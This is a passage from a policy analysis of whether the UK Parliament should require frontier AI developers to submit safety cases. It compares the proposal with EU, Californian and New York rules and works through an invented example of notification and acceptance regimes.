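OpenAI has been more explicit about safety cases. Its September guidelines treat them as the ideal documents for a frontier training run, but leave the review to the company's own senior staff. OpenAI's leaders later proposed industry-wide capability limits, but their proposal leaves open what governments would do.

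Both companies could gain from a rule that also bound their competitors. But supporting legislation in general does not commit either to submitting safety cases in Britain, and a company could reasonably prefer a single American or international standard to a separate British one.

### The case for staying voluntary

Ministers mainly argue that law changes too slowly. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the human rights committee that static regulation might not be the best way to deal with AI. AISI can change its tests whenever a new model makes the old ones obsolete, while Parliament might need years to amend a list of required tests. Narayan also said that people too often think of innovation and safety as a trade-off.

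This is a strong argument against writing particular tests into law, but a much weaker one against requiring safety cases. Parliament could require a developer to justify its model's safety and leave the choice of tests to the developer and the regulator. The business committee itself wants regulation to become more flexible to keep up with the technology.

The government argued against the kill switch on the grounds that Britain cannot control what happens elsewhere, and the same argument applies to a legal duty. If the law asked too much of foreign developers, they might keep their best models out of Britain or stop cooperating with AISI. Anthropic's decision in September to withhold the model makes this threat more believable. It also shows that avoiding legislation does not guarantee cooperation, since Britain had imposed no duty on Anthropic.

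Economic growth is another reason for caution. According to the human rights committee, the government has focused on growth in its approach to AI, although it has also taken important steps to reduce some risks, especially to national security. The business committee calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, so a law that discouraged companies from using AI could be costly.

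But the committee draws the opposite conclusion from this figure. It thinks people and businesses will adopt AI only if they trust it, and that the summer's incidents have damaged their trust. It also thinks Britain could export its expertise in checking AI systems. Narayan agrees that adoption depends on trust, so he and the committee disagree mainly about whether voluntary testing can provide enough trust when companies can choose which models AISI sees.

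## What would a legal duty to submit a safety case have to settle?

If Parliament required AI developers to submit safety cases, it would also need to decide which developers must write them, at what stage, who reads them, and whether a company may go ahead when its argument is poor. The EU, California and New York have all passed laws that make developers document how they manage severe risks, but none of these laws requires official approval before a company releases a model. A British law that required official approval of the safety case before release would go further than any of them. A duty only to file a safety case would add much less, especially for a company that already follows the EU's rules.

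### Which developers would the duty cover?

"Frontier AI" is too loose a term for a statute, because a company has to know in advance whether the law applies to it. Legislators abroad have mostly relied on the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

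Computation is easy to measure, but the amount a dangerous model needs will probably fall as methods improve. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with researchers from Oxford and elsewhere, makes a similar criticism of thresholds based on training cost. It favours a combination of measures that officials can update, and advises against fixing the figures in an Act of Parliament. PauseAI UK's *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, a campaign group's briefing for British politicians, points out that California and New York can change their thresholds only by passing new legislation.

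Anthropic proposed a combined test in June 2026, mainly for the US federal government. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The test would cover a company that trained such a model and spent $2 billion a year on AI research, even if it had no product, but probably not a university that trained an equally large model. Anthropic wants officials to review the thresholds at least once a year and eventually replace the computation threshold with one based on capability.

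A capability threshold would track the danger more closely, but nobody knows what a model can do until someone has tested it. A company that ran the tests itself could also escape the duty by testing badly. Parliament could set thresholds for computation and money to decide who must test, then use the test results to decide who must submit a full safety case. It would also need to let the regulator designate a particular model, in case a small company built an unusually dangerous one.

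### How could Britain reach developers abroad?

The simplest approach would be to apply the duty to any developer that supplies customers in Britain, wherever it trains its models. The EU already does this for its own market. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, a summary of an expert workshop, suggest a wider test for emergencies, under which the law would apply to any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. That could include a company whose model isn't sold in Britain but is used by criminals abroad against British hospitals. However, a British court would struggle to enforce anything against a company with no staff, assets or customers in the country. Outside emergencies, Caputo and colleagues want Britain to rely on credible assurances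 from foreign regulators where it can.

The Tony Blair Institute doubts that Britain has much leverage. Most AI development happens elsewhere, so a rule that only delays a model's release in Britain does little to make anyone safer. Supporters of a British law hope it would influence what companies do in other countries, which Caputo and colleagues call a "London Effect".

A Meta executive told the human rights committee in February 2026 that the company does not build separate models for different countries, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. If Meta had to retrain a model to satisfy a British regulator, its users elsewhere would probably get the safer version too. But a company with one global model can also decide not to release it in a small market instead of changing it. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From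 Turing to Tomorrow*, a GovAI paper on British AI regulation, accept that Britain lacks the EU's power to shape markets.

Models with published weights are even harder, because the developer may have no customers to lose. Caputo and colleagues would offer these developers free evaluations and safety certificates to encourage them to take part. That might attract developers who want a good reputation, but it would do little about the rest.

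### When would the case be due?

PauseAI UK wants developers to publish safety cases, and AISI to evaluate every model, before release. Release is the obvious deadline because it exposes the public to the model, but a safety case due only then would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Dario Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment much earlier, when a company starts training a new frontier model, and again when it starts using the model internally and when it releases it. California has a lighter rule for internal use, which requires large developers to regularly send state officials a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments.

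A safety case written before training can only forecast the model's abilities, because the model does not exist yet. It can still make useful claims that a regulator could examine without knowing how the model will turn out. For example, it can claim that the weights would be hard to steal, that the test environment will contain the model, and that staff will stop the run if they see certain warning signs.

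The law would also have to set how long the company must wait. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and that the responsible agency be able to extend this. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. AISI has measured that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles about every five months. At that rate, it would grow by about half in 90 days (2^(3/5) ≈ 1.5), so a company would lose a good part of its lead during a long review.

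Others think Amodei's proposals are too weak. AI safety experts cited in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* argue that the proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to outlaw AI that is too powerful for people to control.

### How much risk is acceptable, and who decides?

Laws abroad mostly let the company decide how much risk is acceptable. California's law counts an event as catastrophic if it kills 50 people or does $1 billion of damage, but sets no limit on how likely such an event may be. A developer can comply by following its own framework, even if that framework allows a risk most people would reject.

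According to Buhl and colleagues, the regulator usually sets the objective in industries where safety cases are compulsory. The business committee wants ministers to set the limits for AI because they answer to Parliament. SCL reports that the committee also thinks companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know what evidence the limits rest on and how to challenge them. There is a real danger that ministers who want investment in AI will set the limits too loosely, but MPs can attack a lax limit that a minister has published and defend a better one.

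Public limits also make it possible to control the total risk from all models. If 50 models each just met GovAI's illustrative limit of one catastrophe in ten million years, their combined yearly risk could be as high as one in 200,000. No developer is responsible for this combined risk, so a public authority would have to decide whether it was acceptable.

The limit need not be a single number. Besides the "as low as reasonably practicable" principle, Buhl and colleagues mention comparisons, such as requiring a driverless car to be at least as safe as a human driver. Comparing a frontier model with models already on sale, the obvious choice, would let the least careful competitor set the standard. Ministers could instead begin with a written objective for each main danger, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and add figures when the evidence improves.

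### Who would review the case?

The business committee wants a new regulator, with AISI supplying technical evidence. Several others also want a new regulator but disagree about its scope. According to Woollacott, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* calls for a single regulator for AI in general, which could set codes of practice and impose sanctions. Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development, and ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* also concentrates on the most powerful systems. PauseAI UK would instead put AISI on a statutory footing and give it a central part in a system that could delay or block releases.

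In a 2024 paper, the Tony Blair Institute argued against turning AISI into a regulator. It said companies work with AISI because they trust it as an independent technical body, and might stop if it could punish them. It recommended that AISI develop tests and standards and report publicly on whether companies comply, while other bodies enforce the rules. Until a regulator existed, it suggested, ministers could impose penalties based on AISI's evidence, with safeguards against political misuse. Staff from Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft contributed to the paper but did not necessarily endorse all of it.

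This argument has become weaker because Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI even though AISI had no power to punish anyone. Public reports that a company had broken its promises could also damage trust. A better reason for separating the roles is that AISI helps developers design safety tests and should not then rule on whether its own advice was good enough.

The Institute estimates that a separate regulator would take several years to set up. It would also need money and compete with AISI for staff. As of 2024, the government had allocated £400 million to AISI up to the end of the decade, but only £10 million to start building existing regulators' AI capabilities. According to Computer Weekly, several regulators have told the human rights committee that a lack of resources holds them back more than a lack of powers.

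Private auditors could supply some of the missing staff. Amodei would let either a government agency or government-licensed third parties test and audit models. But an auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to please it, as QinetiQ had with the Ministry of Defence. The regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor itself and charging the developer.

Auditors would also need a legal right of access. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has fully delivered it, partly to protect their intellectual property.

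### What happens once the company has written it?

The lightest duty would require developers to write a safety case and keep it on file for inspectors or a court. This would cost the state very little, but officials might not read the argument until an accident had shown it to be wrong.

A notification regime would let the regulator read the safety case before release but not stop the release. Buhl and colleagues think officials could use what they learned to write rules for less advanced models. Some campaigners distrust weak rules. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that such rules can be as bad as none because they make the industry's existing behaviour look legitimate. They were writing about a possible American federal law that would also prevent states from going further. A British notification law would not stop Parliament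 from passing stricter rules later, though it could still give MPs an excuse to turn to other issues.

Amodei and the business committee both want a regulator to be able to block work that poses an unacceptable risk, much as regulators can with chemical plants. This power falls between notification and acceptance. The main difference from acceptance is that a slow review would delay a release under an acceptance regime, but not if the regulator only had a power to block.

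New York came closest to the stronger approach. Its RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in 2025, would have let the attorney general seek a court order to block the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. PauseAI UK expected later amendments to remove or weaken this provision.

### One model under two regimes

In an invented example, an American laboratory plans to release a model in the United States and Britain on 1 June. The model is good at breaking into computer networks, so the laboratory cannot argue that it is incapable of serious harm. Instead, the laboratory claims in its safety case that refusals, monitoring and identity checks would delay a novice attacker by 20 weeks. But the red team never tried the jailbreaks that criminals sell to one another.

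Under a notification regime with 30 days' notice, the laboratory submits its safety case on 1 May. The regulator notices the missing test on 25 May and asks the laboratory to run it. The laboratory replies that the risk is small and releases the model on 1 June, as it is entitled to do. The regulator can warn hospitals and banks, and publish its objection. If criminals attack a hospital in August using a jailbreak they bought, the hospital will have a dated letter showing that the laboratory knew about the gap, which may help it win compensation but will not have prevented the attack.

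Under an acceptance regime with 90 days' notice, the laboratory must submit its case by the beginning of March, and the reviewers find the same gap a few weeks later. This time the laboratory must answer them. It buys jailbreaks, discovers that they cut the delay from 20 weeks to two days, and spends two months strengthening its filters. The regulator accepts the revised case on 20 June, on condition that the laboratory reports any new jailbreak that cuts the delay below ten weeks. British customers get the model about three weeks late. If the laboratory uses the new filters everywhere, people in other countries are safer too.

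The acceptance regime could also turn out badly. The laboratory might decide that Britain is not worth the trouble and release the model only in America, with the original filters. British companies would then lose a useful product, while criminals abroad could still use it to attack a British hospital. The reviewers might also be wrong about the jailbreaks, and the regulator would then have delayed a safe model for nothing. A notification regime would avoid both problems.

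The acceptance regime therefore helps most when the laboratory wants British customers enough to improve the model for everyone. In this example, a power to block would have worked almost as well, because the reviewers found the gap a week before release. If they had needed two more weeks, the model would already have been on sale under that power.

### Secrets, expiry and penalties

Buhl and colleagues say the reviewing body must be able to receive and store safety cases securely, because they contain sensitive information. Developers also worry about espionage, and the Tony Blair Institute warns that if Britain demands deep access to models, other countries may demand the same. The regulator could reduce these risks by reading the most sensitive parts of a safety case on the developer's premises, and by asking for the weights or training data only when a particular claim depends on them.

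PauseAI UK wants safety cases to be public. Full publication would help attackers, but complete secrecy would make it hard for anyone to tell whether the regulator was doing its job. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators publish guidance on how they review safety cases, explain individual decisions and be audited themselves. Developers could also publish a summary of each case.

The law would also need to define when a safety case lapses. A case could expire after a fixed period, perhaps two years, or when something important changes, such as the discovery of a new jailbreak. But users find jailbreaks constantly, and a regulator that had to accept a new case after each one would have little time for other work. The regulator could instead agree on limits in advance, like the ten weeks in the example. The developer would report smaller changes and need fresh acceptance only when a change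 crossed a limit.

Foreign penalties vary widely. According to PauseAI UK, the maximum fine is $1 million in California and between $1 million and $3 million in New York, while the EU can fine developers of general-purpose models €15 million or 3% of turnover. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, a 3% fine would be $300 million, which is 300 times the Californian maximum.

The Tony Blair Institute thinks fines have a limited effect on companies' behaviour. It mentions other possible sanctions, including delays to a model's release and the loss of government contracts or access to British resources such as UK Biobank, a large store of health data. Parliament would also need to make it an offence to mislead the regulator, since many of the tests in a safety case will have been run only by the developer.

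Finally, the law should not let a company use an accepted safety case as a defence in court. Amodei argues that companies should still have to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have followed all AI regulations.

### What would Britain add to the laws abroad?

The nearest foreign equivalent to a safety case, and a very close one, is the Safety and Security Model Report in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though it is not part of the Act. A developer that follows it gives the report to the AI Office, which enforces these rules, by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the developer must justify its view that the remaining risks are acceptable, describe its safety margins, and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.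 It must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | A British acceptance regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | A report on each model | A safety framework, with a shorter report on each new model | A safety framework | A safety case for each model |
| Who sets the acceptable risk | The company | The company | The company | Ministers or a regulator |
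| Whether release needs approval | No | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | For Parliament to decide |

A company that follows the EU Code could adapt its Model Report for Britain with little new writing, and the regulator could save time by accepting the same format. But the company would also have to meet a limit it had not set and convince a reviewer before release. The European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but the company does not need its permission to release one. AISI has no right to see the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, so even a British notification regime would give it information it could not otherwise demand.

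A company that complies only with the American laws, including the RAISE Act from January 2027, would have more to do, because those laws do not require it to argue in its framework or reports that a particular model is safe enough.

SB 315 in Illinois, another transparency measure that Anthropic supported, provides for annual audits. These would put some outside pressure on a company to keep its promises, but a developer can release several models between audits. An audit of whether the company followed its procedures would also not show whether those procedures were adequate. A British reviewer would have to judge whether they were adequate for each model.

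Britain could also accept safety tests done in other countries. The Tony Blair Institute proposes that Britain not repeat public-safety tests that a model has passed in another country that signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. This would save companies much work, but none of the foreign laws in the table requires a model to pass an official test. For now, Britain could accept foreign test results as evidence but would still have to judge the safety case's argument.

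### Should Parliament compel developers at all?

Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases suit a fast-changing technology because the regulator can set the outcome and let developers choose the method. The alternative is a list of specific rules, such as tests that every company must run. That list may be wrong if experts do not know which tests reduce the risk, and it will be slow to change. It also gives developers no reason to invent better methods. Developers know more about their models than officials do, and the few companies at the frontier can afford to produce safety cases.

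Rules also have advantages, since anyone can read them, companies know what is required of them, and officials can apply them consistently. Reviewing a safety case takes judgement, which leaves more room for favouritism and mistakes. Buhl and colleagues accept that neither approach is always better, and suggest combining them. A regulator could set fixed rules for well-understood risks and require safety cases for the rest. As frontier models advanced, the regulator could turn the best methods from earlier safety cases into rules for older kinds of model.

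The most serious objection is that the science is immature. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI*, Karnofsky (2024) warns that premature regulation could be badly designed and obstruct progress. He also thinks that a mature understanding of the risks could easily take decades, which is too long to wait. He proposes that companies adopt rough rules early and keep revising them, and that governments encourage this. He would judge companies partly on how often they revise their rules and whether they list their unresolved questions. A regulator could judge early safety cases in the same way. Karnofsky wrote the paper before he led the revision of Anthropic's policy.

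Buhl and colleagues similarly advise decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust, which is an argument for starting with notification. But they also say that a developer should not deploy a sufficiently advanced system if it cannot write an adequate safety case. An acceptance regime would enforce that principle, and could also amount to a ban on some models for as long as the necessary evidence did not exist. There may be good reasons for such a ban, but Parliament should make that choice knowingly when it votes on the duty to submit safety cases.

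The shortage of reviewers looks more manageable because there are few developers. If five companies each submitted safety cases for three models a year, at two stages per model, the regulator would receive 30 safety cases a year. If reviewing each one took ten people six weeks, the regulator would need about 40 full-time reviewers. The government could afford that many, though it might have to pay unusually high salaries to attract them from the companies.

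Companies will also be tempted to argue for the conclusion they want. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. He adds that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law while keeping its own policy for real decisions. A British law could require a company to submit the same safety case that its managers used, which would make it illegal to submit one written only for the regulator. The regulator could also pay an outside group to write the opposing argument, as Buhl and colleagues suggest. Both measures would make dishonesty easier to detect, though they would not make a reluctant company honest.

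Companies might withhold their models from Britain. A duty to submit a safety case would give them little reason to do so, because they already give the EU a similar document. An acceptance regime would give them a stronger reason, particularly if no other country had one. Parliament could pass both in a single Act, starting with the duty to submit and letting ministers introduce the power to refuse acceptance later, with a further vote in both Houses. Companies would know what was coming, and the regulator would have time to hire and learn. But ministers could put off introducing the power for years, so the Act would need to set a date by which they had to put it to a vote.
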